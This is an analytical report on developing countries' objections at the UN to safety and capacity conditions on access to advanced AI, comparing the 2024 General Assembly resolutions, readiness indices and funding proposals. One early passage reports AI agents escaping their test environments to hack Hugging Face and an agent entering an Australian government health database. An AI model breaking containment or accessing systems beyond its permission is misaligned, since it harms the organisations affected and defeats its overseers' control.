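# Developing-country objections to safety and capacity conditions on access to advanced AI

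## What the dispute is about

Governments at the United Nations disagree about whether a country should have to meet safety or capacity conditions before it can obtain the most advanced artificial intelligence or help write the rules for it. Many developing countries object to such conditions. A safety condition requires a recipient to show adequate safeguards or security before it receives an AI model, the chips that run one, or related technology. A capacity condition, which may be written into rules or exist only in practice, requires a country to have certain institutions, skills or infrastructure first. It can exclude a country from rule-making as well as from the technology.

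Uruguay raised the objection on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, on 13 May 2026, in talks ahead of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Group of 77 (2026) said that interoperability should help countries cooperate "rather than impose standards that many countries may lack the capacity to implement". Interoperability here means that different national AI rules and tests can work together without being identical.

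Supporters of conditions reply that a weakly secured system can harm people anywhere, including people who never chose to use it. France made much of the case for this on 23 September 2026, when it convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise, knowledge that can serve peaceful or harmful ends, easier to reach in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. Two recent incidents are also good evidence that harm crosses borders. In July, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government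 database of health statistics. But both incidents began with an American company's systems, so they are no evidence that poorer recipients are the most likely source of harm, and they support testing developers at least as well as they support screening buyers.

The objectors differ in their positions, and they do not oppose safety as such. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from the same week. Pakistan's foreign minister took calls to slow frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) seriously, but added, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." Nigeria's vice president was blunter, saying, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Analysts often call such claims "technological self-determination", meaning a country's ability to decide for itself how to develop, adopt and govern technology.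 Delegates mostly talk of sovereignty, national priorities and technology transfer. India's external affairs minister came closest to the analysts' phrase when he defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models.

### Four kinds of barrier

A country may go without advanced AI because a law forbids the sale, the supplier refuses to sell, the standards cost too much to meet, or the country lacks money or infrastructure. Speakers on both sides conflate these barriers. Strictly, a barrier is a condition only if someone who can remove it has said what the recipient must do, and the recipient could in principle do it.

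Governments impose legal bars, mainly through export controls, which restrict the supply of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. Some controls contain a condition, such as a licence that the exporter's government grants once the buyer has secured its data centre. Others sort countries by category. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, discussed "trusted partner" access to American models in June 2026. If "trusted" means allied, no amount of safety work would qualify a country that is not an ally, and calling the requirement a "condition" would be misleading.

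A company can also decide for itself to refuse access to a model. It may have no legal duty to sell to everyone, and it may refuse because of fear of misuse, legal risk or lack of commercial interest. This is a private decision, and it becomes a safety condition only when the company publishes criteria that a customer can meet.

The Group of 77's complaint in May was about standards, which take money and skilled staff to meet even when nobody forbids access. Finland and Norway launched an appeal in September 2026 for testing before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards, and by the Norwegian government's count 22 leaders backed it at the start. Whether such standards exclude anyone depends on the consequences of not meeting them. *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, suggests that certification could move from voluntary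 to mandatory once the industry has shared standards for disclosing how AI systems work. UNCTAD was discussing developers rather than states, but a small developer in Dhaka would have to pay for its certificate out of far less revenue than a Californian one. Once certification became compulsory, the standard would be a condition in the strict sense, and for those who could not afford the certificate it would also be a capacity condition, whatever its drafters intended.

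A condition on access is something that someone sets and can waive, so lack of money or infrastructure is not one. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the World Bank's hopes for AI in poor countries depend on closing gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. A clinic without power would be no better off if every exporting government dropped its controls. The distinction is less clear where a few firms own the infrastructure, because a shortage may then be partly the supplier's choice. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports a joint statement from July 2026 in which two networks of civil society groups from developing countries complained that a few corporations control the basic infrastructure of compute (the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI), and that even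 open-source models often depend on proprietary systems for hosting.

The same distinction applies to developing countries' demand for a say in the rules. The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister told the Security Council that developing nations should not simply receive norms they had not adequately helped to create. Member states can vote in the General Assembly without passing a readiness test. Small delegations stay quiet in technical talks mostly because of the cost of sending people who can follow them, and some important talks take place in groups such as the G7, where they have no seat.

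### Two senses of capacity

"Capacity" has two meanings in these debates. One is an entry requirement, such as trained regulators or secure data centres, that a country must meet before it gets the technology. Developing countries also ask richer ones for help with skills, institutions, infrastructure and finance, which UN texts call capacity-building. The Group of 77 used both senses within a few minutes in May, when it objected to standards that many countries cannot implement and then asked for capacity-building, better access to finance, and technology transfer "on concessional and preferential terms". In September the prime minister of Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access, and the prime minister of DR Congo backed a proposed capacity-building fund.

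A government that cites its lack of capacity to get help also gives its critics a reason to make it wait. The dispute is therefore largely about order. Defenders of conditions want at least some safeguards in place before the technology arrives, while the objectors want help and technology to come together. The Group of 77 set its own condition, saying that discussions on accountability and oversight "can only be meaningful" if concrete efforts to close the digital divides accompany them.

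The case for a capacity condition depends on which capacity a state lacks. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*, a 2026 paper on cybersecurity and household governance, draws on recent scholarship that divides the gap into four parts: infrastructure and access, technical talent, participation in global forums, and the institutional ability to turn international norms into domestic enforcement. The paper adds that a state may win a seat in a standards body without the resulting standard ever reaching its people's homes. Weak enforcement affects whether a government could stop misuse on its own territory, but lacking a seat in a standards body does not, so it would be an odd reason to withhold a model.

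Access is of little use without some capacity to use it. The UN's scientific panel on AI said in November 2026 that countries can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own, but that the results always depend on investment in data, suitable compute, skills, workflows and institutions. The panel's brief, as reported in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), makes being refused a frontier model less serious, since narrower systems may be enough for many tasks. It also offers little support for the view that access alone would close the gap. The panel also wanted effective guardrails on frontier models before and during deployment.

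### Measuring readiness and requiring it

Several international bodies publish measures of "AI readiness". Despite the name, the measures in common use were not designed as tests that countries must pass. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, launched its Readiness Assessment Methodology in December 2022 because member states had asked for a way of "identifying their status" along several dimensions. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* reports that UNESCO and India's electronics and IT ministry jointly released the results of India's assessment at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

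The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* is closer to a league table. It covers 174 economies as of 2023 on four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. For each underlying indicator *x*, the IMF computes

(*x* − *x*min) / (*x*max − *x*min),

where *x*min and *x*max are the lowest and highest values in the sample. It averages the indicators within each dimension and then averages the four dimensions, which gives a score between 0 and 1. Singapore gets 0.80, the United States 0.77, China 0.63, India 0.49 and Bangladesh 0.38, according to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*. IndiaAI, an Indian government portal, also put India in 72nd place. The IMF advises against that use: several indicators rest on perceptions, and it wants countries to look for areas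 to improve rather than for their rank.

Suppose an exporting government ignored the advice and required a score of 0.5 for access. China would pass and India would narrowly fail. The score would depend partly on postal reliability, the mean tariff rate and how flexibly employers set wages. These may well affect how fast an economy takes up AI, which is what the IMF set out to measure, but they don't show whether a ministry could protect a dangerous model from theft. The standard for passing would also shift with other countries' results. A country with 40 broadband subscriptions per 100 people scores 0.5 on that item if the sample runs from 0 to 80, but 0.4 once the leader reaches 100. The threshold would also sort countries largely by income. High-income countries dominate the top of the index, and a World Bank blog post names Rwanda as the only low-income country that a new study classed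 as an overperformer.

The UN Development Programme's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 country assessments, made in response to government demand, but does not score or rank countries. It argues that AI already enters public systems through procurement and vendors' platforms, so readiness becomes a way to find out which weaknesses hold a country back and where dependence is growing. A test before access would come too late for these everyday systems. This argument applies less to a frontier model that its developer has not yet released.

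### Resolution 1514 and the readiness argument

The readiness argument is the claim that others may refuse a people or a state a freedom or good until they judge it prepared. It has a bad name at the UN because of colonial rule. The UN Charter required colonial powers to "develop" self-government in their territories. The International Court of Justice (2019), in its advisory opinion on the Chagos Archipelago, described that regime as based on the progressive development of institutions to lead the population towards self-determination. A colonial power that wanted to stay could always judge that the institutions were not yet developed enough.

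On 14 December 1960 the UN General Assembly rejected that excuse in resolution 1514 (XV), the *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*. Under paragraph 3, "inadequacy of political, economic, social or educational preparedness" should never be used as a "pretext for delaying independence". The vote was 89 to none, with nine abstentions. According to the Assembly's voting record, Australia, Belgium, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. The Court noted that none of the states voting contested the right to self-determination, but that some abstaining states cited the time needed to put it into effect. That is a milder form of the argument that paragraph 3 rules out.

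The Assembly held that a territory's lack of preparation was no reason to delay independence, and in paragraph 5 it called for the transfer of power "without any conditions or reservations". According to a United Nations summary of a debate in the Assembly's Fourth Committee, one delegate argued that if the administering powers had failed to provide adequate infrastructure, the territories should have independence and could then seek international assistance. Developing countries now make a similar request about AI, asking that their lack of capacity be treated as a reason to help them rather than to delay access.

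Even so, no delegate or scholar appears to have applied paragraph 3 to AI, so the link is an analyst's inference. It is also open to the objection that paragraph 3 concerns a people's own political status, while an AI model is somebody else's product and its misuse can harm third parties. Colonial comparisons are common in the field, but they mostly concern extraction and dependency. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) describes a fear in Africa and Latin America that AI will repeat colonial patterns of taking resources and creating dependence, and the civil society groups in Lean's report wrote of "neocolonial structures of development". *Decolonial AI* (2020) is closer to the subject of conditions, as it warns that countries may copy AI governance guidelines that do not fit the needs and constraints of developing countries.

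### The actors and the force of a resolution

Developing countries hold a majority in the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the September 2026 debate, up from five in 2022. The Group of 77, which 77 developing countries formed in June 1964 to negotiate jointly on economic questions, now has 134 members. Its chair rotates each year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. The group speaks together with China, although China is also one of the two leading producers of AI and has its own models to offer.

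Governments and companies outside the Group control most of what it wants. Exporting governments, above all the United States, decide what may leave their territory, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide, within the law, whom to serve. At the September Security Council meeting, where the chief executives of both companies spoke, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting international dialogue on AI drift toward global governance.

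Assembly resolutions bind neither group, since they have no binding force of their own outside the UN's internal affairs. The United Nations University's *Assembly for Peace Handbook* (2024) explains that Article 10 of the Charter gives the Assembly power to discuss and recommend. Resolutions can still count as evidence of customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. To decide whether a resolution is such evidence, the International Court of Justice looks at its content, the conditions of its adoption and whether states accept the norm as law. The Court found that resolution 1514, though formally a recommendation, declared an existing customary right to self-determination. However, the Court quoted from paragraphs 1, 2, 5 and 6 in its passage on the resolution's normative wording and left out paragraph 3.

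Consensus resolutions, which the UN General Assembly adopts without a vote, can set up UN bodies, request reports and fix wording that negotiators cite for years. Every side must be able to accept every sentence. A single paragraph in the preamble to the Assembly's 2024 resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* covers both AI's promise for development and the risks of systems "without adequate safeguards". Such resolutions cannot oblige the US government to license a chip, a company to sell a model or a donor to pay for a data centre. They have more influence on standards, because the governments and technical bodies that write those standards may borrow the Assembly's terms.

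## The two General Assembly resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led work on resolution 78/265, adopted on 21 March, and China led work on resolution 78/311, adopted on 1 July. In both, member states resolve to narrow the AI divide, the gap between and within countries in the ability to use, build and govern AI. Neither resolution makes access depend on a country's readiness or gives any country a right of access. The wording is otherwise loose enough that both exporters who want safety conditions and importers who object to them can quote it in support.

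### Sponsors and negotiation

Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024) reports that the March resolution drew on voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in July 2023 from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to develop AI in a "safe, secure, and transparent" manner. The resolution's standard is AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy". If Roll Call is right, a standard that the whole Assembly endorsed began as a promise by American firms to their own government, which is roughly the pattern that developing countries complain about.

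Other governments were able to change the text, however. The US mission introduced it on 11 March, and EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* reports 54 co-sponsors at that stage. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that the American ambassador had been working since December to win China's support and that her diplomats accepted comments and changes from 120 countries. Developing countries asked for language on threats to jobs, and on electricity and broadband as "conditions for fair access" to AI. A country that lacks these conditions is meant to get help, whereas one that fails to meet an exporter's conditions would be refused access.

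The text that the Assembly adopted clearly kept the point about jobs, in a clause on helping workers in developing countries who lose out. The point about infrastructure became vaguer. The text refers to help with "digital infrastructure connectivity" and "major structural impediments", but does not mention "electricity" or "broadband".

By the day of adoption, the draft had 123 sponsors, including China, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and it passed without a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* quotes the American representative, who introduced it, as saying that countries must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us". She also spoke of AI-generated content in elections, disease diagnosis and flood prediction. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan,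 then the US national security adviser, listed equitable access first among the resolution's aims, ahead of managing risks. Neither presented the resolution as a basis for screening recipients.

China tabled its own draft on 25 June with 27 other countries, including Cuba, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Zambia. China Daily (2024) reported four rounds of consultations among member states, plus bilateral exchanges. The UN General Assembly adopted this resolution without a vote too, and it had 143 sponsors in the end, including the United States. China Daily's figure of over 140 countries "saying yes" refers to these sponsors.

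Just over 100 states sponsored both drafts, which makes it hard to sort governments into a safety camp behind Washington and a development camp behind Beijing. Cuba, Iran, Russia and Venezuela sponsored only China's draft, while Argentina, India and the Philippines sponsored only the American one. India's absence from the Chinese list is striking, given how firmly its foreign minister later defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem. But sponsorship has few consequences for a government, and India did not block the consensus.

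It is hard to establish what China gave up to get so many sponsors, because no earlier draft appears to be public. The draft it tabled on 25 June has the same wording as the resolution the UN General Assembly adopted six days later, so any softening came before then. The qualifiers in the text offer some clues. The word "voluntary" appears three times, describing funding initiatives, research laboratories and cooperation frameworks. The Secretary-General must produce a requested report "within existing resources", and equal opportunities in AI are tied to respect for intellectual property rights. Richer states usually want such phrases in a text about helping poorer ones, though China may have offered some of them unprompted. Nate Evans, the spokesman for the US mission, said the day after adoption that the negotiations had made the Chinese text "further the vision and approach the U.S. set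 out in March".

### The main clauses compared

The UN General Assembly's March resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is longer and broader than the July one. Their main clauses compare as follows.

| Subject | Resolution 78/265 (March, US-led) | Resolution 78/311 (July, China-led) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and international law, privacy-preserving, oriented to sustainable development, responsible | The same list without the last three items, plus the principle of AI "for good for all" |
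| Developing countries | Paragraph 4: help towards "inclusive and equitable access" | Preamble: "equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI; paragraph 1: capacity-building in line with their needs and priorities |
| Finance | Paragraph 4: more research funding, and financing as a matter of urgency; no sum | Paragraph 2: more financing and technical assistance, including through voluntary initiatives; no sum |
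| Technology transfer | "On mutually agreed terms" (paragraphs 3 and 4) | "On mutually agreed terms" (preamble and paragraph 5) |
| Open models | Paragraph 6: research into the benefits and risks of AI in bridging divides, including open-source AI | Preamble: benefits and potential risks of open models; paragraph 7: states to consider both before wider use |
| Business environment | Paragraph 9: a need to collaborate on a "non-discriminatory" one | Paragraph 6: a call on the international community to provide one |
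| Human rights | Paragraph 5: states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Paragraph 3: respect for human rights; no call to stop using any system |
| Military AI | Outside the definition of the systems covered | Outside the resolution's scope |

The definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" is a list of good qualities. Neither resolution sets a threshold or tests for measuring them, or names a body to decide whether a system passes. An exporter that refused to send a powerful model to a ministry whose servers were easy to break into could cite the word "secure", but it would have to find the actual security requirements somewhere else. The March resolution does encourage investment in physical security and in the security of AI systems, but it encourages all states to do this, including those that build the models.

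Paragraph 2 of the American-led March resolution comes closer than anything else in either text to limiting safety conditions. In it the Assembly stresses that the standard should "promote, not hinder, digital transformation and equitable access to their benefits", particularly for developing countries. This wording strongly supports objectors, but it refers only to access to "benefits". If a clinic in Malawi got cheap and accurate diagnoses from a service that a foreign company ran abroad, it would have a benefit of AI, but Malawi's government would have no model, no chips and no control over whether the service continued.

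The July preamble is stronger on this point, because a country that can only rent a foreign service does not have an equal opportunity to design or develop AI. But the phrase about equal opportunity is in the preamble, which explains the resolution's purposes, rather than in the numbered paragraphs, where the Assembly makes its requests.

The two texts also differ on human rights. In March the Assembly called on states and others to "refrain from or cease" using systems that are impossible to operate in line with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. A supplier could cite this clause when refusing to sell software for tracking dissidents, for example, and the refusal would be based on what the software does rather than on the buyer's wealth or skill. In *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, ARTICLE 19 and other civil society groups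 strongly commended the clause. In July the Assembly said only that human rights and international law must be respected, which would give a supplier less support for such a refusal.

The same groups criticised the exclusion of military AI, partly because there is no standard for classifying systems that can serve both military and civilian purposes. They were worried about human rights, but the exclusion also matters for access, because the models and chips that exporters most want to control are the ones with possible military uses. An exporter can argue that selling them falls outside both resolutions, and that the language on equal opportunities and fair business therefore does not apply.

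The July text is somewhat more favourable to open models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it without asking permission each time, so the developer cannot easily impose conditions later. In *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building*, Carlos Correa (2024), the executive director of the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, singles out the clauses on open models and on the business environment as crucial. He writes that open models can be essential for building capacity in poorer countries. He quotes the Assembly's mention of "potential risks" but does not discuss it. He also credits the resolution with calling for robust frameworks against misuse such as cyberattacks, though its numbered paragraphs contain no such call.

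### Neither a readiness test nor a right of access

The word "readiness" appears once in the body of each resolution. In March the Assembly took note of UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, a self-assessment tool. In July it said that missing infrastructure and skills contribute to divides, including "different levels of readiness to make use of and benefit from" AI. Both uses describe a country's current situation, and in July the Assembly proposed help as the remedy. It did not suggest in either resolution that suppliers should wait until a country is ready.

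Neither resolution set an entry requirement for rule-making. Both preambles express support for developing countries' "effective, equitable and meaningful participation" in international forums on AI governance, in the same sentences as capacity-building. The March preamble also calls for governance that is "responsive to the different needs and capacities" of developed and developing countries. A standard that only rich countries could implement would be hard to reconcile with that wording, which anticipates the Group of 77's later complaint about unaffordable standards.

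But a country that claimed access as a right would have a weak case. Both resolutions are recommendations, in which the Assembly "encourages", "calls upon" and "emphasizes". A right also requires someone with a duty to fulfil it, and paragraph 6 of the July resolution is addressed to "the international community", which cannot itself supply chips or grant licences. Where the Assembly does name the states that should help, it asks developed countries and "those developing countries in a position to do so" to increase cooperation, but it does not specify by how much or set out any consequences if they do nothing.

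### Does paragraph 6 allow a safety condition?

In paragraph 6 of the July resolution, the Assembly calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The phrase was already in paragraph 9 of the March resolution, where the Assembly recognised the need for governments, companies and others to work together towards such an environment. In July the Assembly called for it outright and gave the phrase its own paragraph. Even so, reports of the July resolution usually presented the phrase as a Chinese contribution, and they quoted it more than any other.

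The rest of the sentence, which gets less attention, applies the business environment across the life cycle of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. An exporting government can read those words as limiting the Assembly's request for fair trade to AI that meets that standard. The definition of the life cycle supports this reading because it includes sale, procurement, use and operation as well as design. A model may be secure in its developer's data centre but not in a buyer's, so its security depends partly on who receives it. On this reading, a seller who checks the buyer's safeguards is doing what the resolution asks.

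An importing government can answer that "safe, secure and trustworthy" describes the AI, not the customer. In the March resolution, "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" is a defined term for a kind of civilian AI. The two resolutions use it dozens of times, often where reading it as a filter on buyers makes no sense, as when the Assembly supports "promoting" such systems for sustainable development. On this view, paragraph 6 means that trade in civilian AI should be open to all. The July resolution also reaffirms the March one, in which the safety standard was supposed to promote access.

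The wording admits a safety condition, in my view of the grammar an exporter might say, but it does not require one.

The word "non-discriminatory" sets a stricter limit. If an exporter demands guarded servers and usage logs from every buyer, whether in Norway or Nigeria, that fits both readings reasonably well, since requirements can apply equally to everyone. A rule that licenses allies and refuses everyone else, whatever their security, is much harder to reconcile with the paragraph. The objectors care most about a case between these two, in which a requirement is the same for all but poor countries can rarely afford to meet it. The Assembly did not say whether that counts as discrimination.

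The vagueness of paragraph 6 may be deliberate. In *Framing AI at the UN*, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) argue that China's language on AI at the UN in 2024 and 2025 was intentionally ambiguous, using broad principles that suit many political systems and leave China free to set its own domestic policy. That may well describe Chinese diplomacy, but it cannot fully explain paragraph 6, because the paragraph's main phrase was already in the American-led text and any sentence that 143 states agree to sponsor is likely to be vague.

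### China's complaint about American investment rules

When Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, introduced the July draft, he said that most people, especially in developing countries, had not yet had real access to AI or benefited from it, according to China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024).

Fu also spoke to reporters that day about a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. "We are firmly opposed to these sanctions," he said, as quoted in ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He argued that the rule would divide the world over AI standards, and said that American actions did not foster the inclusive business environment called for in the resolution, which the United States had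 just co-sponsored.

The complaint has some basis in paragraph 6, since a rule aimed at investment in one country treats that country differently. But it has little to do with the access Fu had described in the hall. The Treasury's rule concerned American investment in China, a leading producer of AI, and dropping it would not have helped a university in Zambia get chips. American controls on chip exports raise the question of discrimination more directly for other developing countries.

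In the July preamble, the Assembly notes "with concern" that actions inconsistent with international law and the UN Charter could hinder AI development and cooperation. China often says that unilateral sanctions break international law, so its diplomats could read this sentence as a criticism of American policy. The United States does not accept that its restrictions are unlawful, so it could sponsor a resolution containing the sentence without criticising itself.

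Fu still thanked the United States for its positive role and called the two resolutions complementary, describing the American one as "more general" and the Chinese one as focused on capacity-building. Bloomberg (2024) nonetheless considered the July resolution important mainly as part of the two countries' rivalry to write the rules for AI. By September, China's foreign minister was drawing a broader principle from the resolution, telling a meeting about it that countries should "not erect walls, decouple or discriminate" (Wang, 2024, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*). Of these points, only the one about discrimination is in the Assembly's text. Wang also offered developing countries training workshops that did not depend on the United States.

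### The terms of technology transfer

Technology transfer means passing technology and know-how to another country. Both resolutions support it "on mutually agreed terms", so the holder of the technology must consent. A company may refuse, set a price, or insist that the buyer secure its servers first. The "mutually agreed" wording leaves more room for safety conditions than paragraph 6 does, because a supplier who relies on it need not show that its demands are fair or that it applies them to everyone.

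In May 2026, the Group of 77 and China called for transfer on "concessional and preferential terms". Neither adjective appears in the 2024 resolutions. If a health ministry can afford $2 million a year for a system whose owner charges $10 million, they can reach a deal on mutually agreed terms only if the owner accepts less or the ministry finds more. On concessional terms, the company, its government or an international fund would cover the missing $8 million. Governments that resist the phrase have an obvious reason, since private firms own most of the technology and a state that promised it at a low price would have to pay those firms or compel them to supply it.

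Developing countries can reasonably reply that when a small ministry negotiates with one of the few companies that can supply a system, "mutual" agreement may amount to accepting the company's terms. Some also see technology transfer as a matter of justice, and said so at the meeting that adopted the March resolution, where the Assembly was also marking the International Day for the Elimination of Racial Discrimination. Uganda, speaking for the African Group, stressed debt relief and the transfer of technology, including digital technology, and said, "Building a future of justice requires mending an unjust past." Haiti, speaking for the Caribbean Community, listed technology transfer among the areas where systematic discrimination persists.

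Neither delegate was speaking about the AI draft. But if their argument applies to AI, richer countries owe at least some technology as a form of repair, and a party that owes something does not normally set the conditions for providing it.

Concessional terms help a country meet a capacity condition if the funding also covers what the condition requires. They would not remove safety conditions, because a supplier that fears theft or misuse could cut its price by 80 per cent and still demand guarded servers.

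### The follow-up reports and the proposed Global Fund

In the last paragraph of the July resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on the "unique challenges" that developing countries face in building AI capacity and to make recommendations. The report was due at the Assembly's eightieth session, which ended in September 2026. No separate report seems to be publicly available. The Secretary-General may not have needed to write one, because the Assembly asked for an answer within existing "processes and documents", and a passage in another report could meet that request.

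A different text, the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, called for a fuller treatment of funding. That month an advisory body to the Secretary-General had recommended a global fund for AI, arguing that no existing fund had the scale and mandate to "put a floor under the AI divide". The Secretary-General published a costed version of the proposal in July 2025, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

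The report sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity". Tier 0 countries have unreliable connectivity, unstable power, few experts and usually no national AI strategy. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy. Tier 4 countries train their own large models. The proposed Global Fund for AI would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and move a group of tier 0 countries to tier 1 in two to four years. It would pay for a minimum of skills, compute, data and models, as well as a national strategy and participation in international cooperation.

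These tiers reverse a capacity condition, because a country qualifies for the Fund by lacking capacity. The delegate in the decolonisation debate similarly wanted territories to get independence and help together. But the report suggests attaching conditions later, by paying out some of the money only when a country reaches agreed milestones. Its model is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. A country that missed a milestone would risk losing money, not permission to use a model. Donors would sit on the steering committee alongside UN bodies and representatives of the recipients, and national authorities would help to draw up the plans. Whether recipients saw the milestones as their own goals or as another standard set by richer states would depend on how much say they had over them.

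The report describes tier 1 countries as able to "participate effectively" in international dialogues on AI governance, and says that a minimum of capacity makes meaningful participation possible. This is an argument for funding capacity, but someone could also use it to argue that tier 0 countries should wait to take part in rule-making until they have that capacity, which the report does not propose. The report also calls for attention to states' interests in "technological autonomy". That phrase is close to the analysts' "technological self-determination", but it comes from the UN Secretariat, not a delegation.

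The sums are small for the task. The UN counts 92 vulnerable states, a category that covers the least developed, landlocked developing and small island developing countries. Split evenly, the Fund's opening range would give each of them between $11 million and $33 million, which may be why the report refers to a first cohort. A summit on AI in Africa resolved in 2025 to create a $60 billion fund, at least 20 times the size of the UN's. But the report warns that several such announcements had no clear source of money, and that even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might still get nothing.

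It is also unclear who would pay into the UN's Fund. Governments and philanthropies would provide the core funding voluntarily. The report also proposes that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. To raise $1 billion a year, the platforms would need to apply the higher rate to $2 trillion of transactions, or the lower one to $10 trillion. The report cites an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but that is well under $200 million a year, and companies can stop donating more easily than passengers can avoid a ticket charge. Other options include bonds that donors would repay over many years, and cancelling a country's debt if it invests an equivalent amount in AI.

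The UN's tracker, *Objective 5.9*, marks the work on financing as completed, but the milestone was the submission of the report. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres was still saying he would soon present recommendations for the Fund. A cheaper scheme, a UN-backed network on AI capacity-building, had moved faster, and more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for it.

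The subject came up again in November at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. Participants called for both human control of frontier models and shared regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power, but they did not make access to the chips conditional on the safeguards. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The summit's closing document urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more but did not specify an amount. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and there is still no public total of pledges to the Global Fund.

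## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN member states also committed to setting up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. The panel presented a preliminary report at the Dialogue's first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Neither body can provide or withhold models, but the records of the process show which safety rules developing countries say they would accept and what they want in return.

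### Negotiating resolution 79/325

In January 2025 the Group of 77 began by complaining about missing infrastructure and skills, which it said can leave countries with "different levels of readiness" to benefit from AI. The phrase comes from the July 2024 resolution, and the Group used it again a year later. The Group also wanted the Dialogue to have "a strong intergovernmental foundation", which in UN usage means governments, rather than companies or experts, control the outcome.

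Costa Rica and Spain chaired the negotiations, which took eight months, and Kenya negotiated for the Group of 77. When the General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, the Group warned others not to mistake its flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities, and it listed capacity-building first among them. It had also pressed for a say in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity.

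It seems to have won little on the Dialogue's outcome or continuity. The Dialogue ends with a non-binding summary by its two co-chairs. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has a three-year remit.

### What the panel and the Dialogue may do

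The panel consists of 40 experts from all five UN regions, serving in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Resolution 79/325 calls for a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because these would politicise the panel's evidence. The panel can therefore report that methods for controlling AI lag behind its abilities, but it cannot recommend that the United States license a chip export or that Kenya post guards at a server room.

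The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and has no power to set standards, certify systems or allocate money. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its mandate, under which governments and others discuss cooperation and share what works, to support sustainable development and help with "closing the digital divides between and within countries". This purpose suits developing countries well because it mentions development but not safety, although safe AI is one of the Dialogue's four themes. The Dialogue does not cover military AI.

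Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador and co-chair, said at the opening that the aim was to understand differences rather than eliminate them, according to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' transcript of the first plenary. Speech-recognition software produced this and the other Geneva transcripts, and the UN does not treat them as official records. They garble some names and words, so quotations from them may not be exact.

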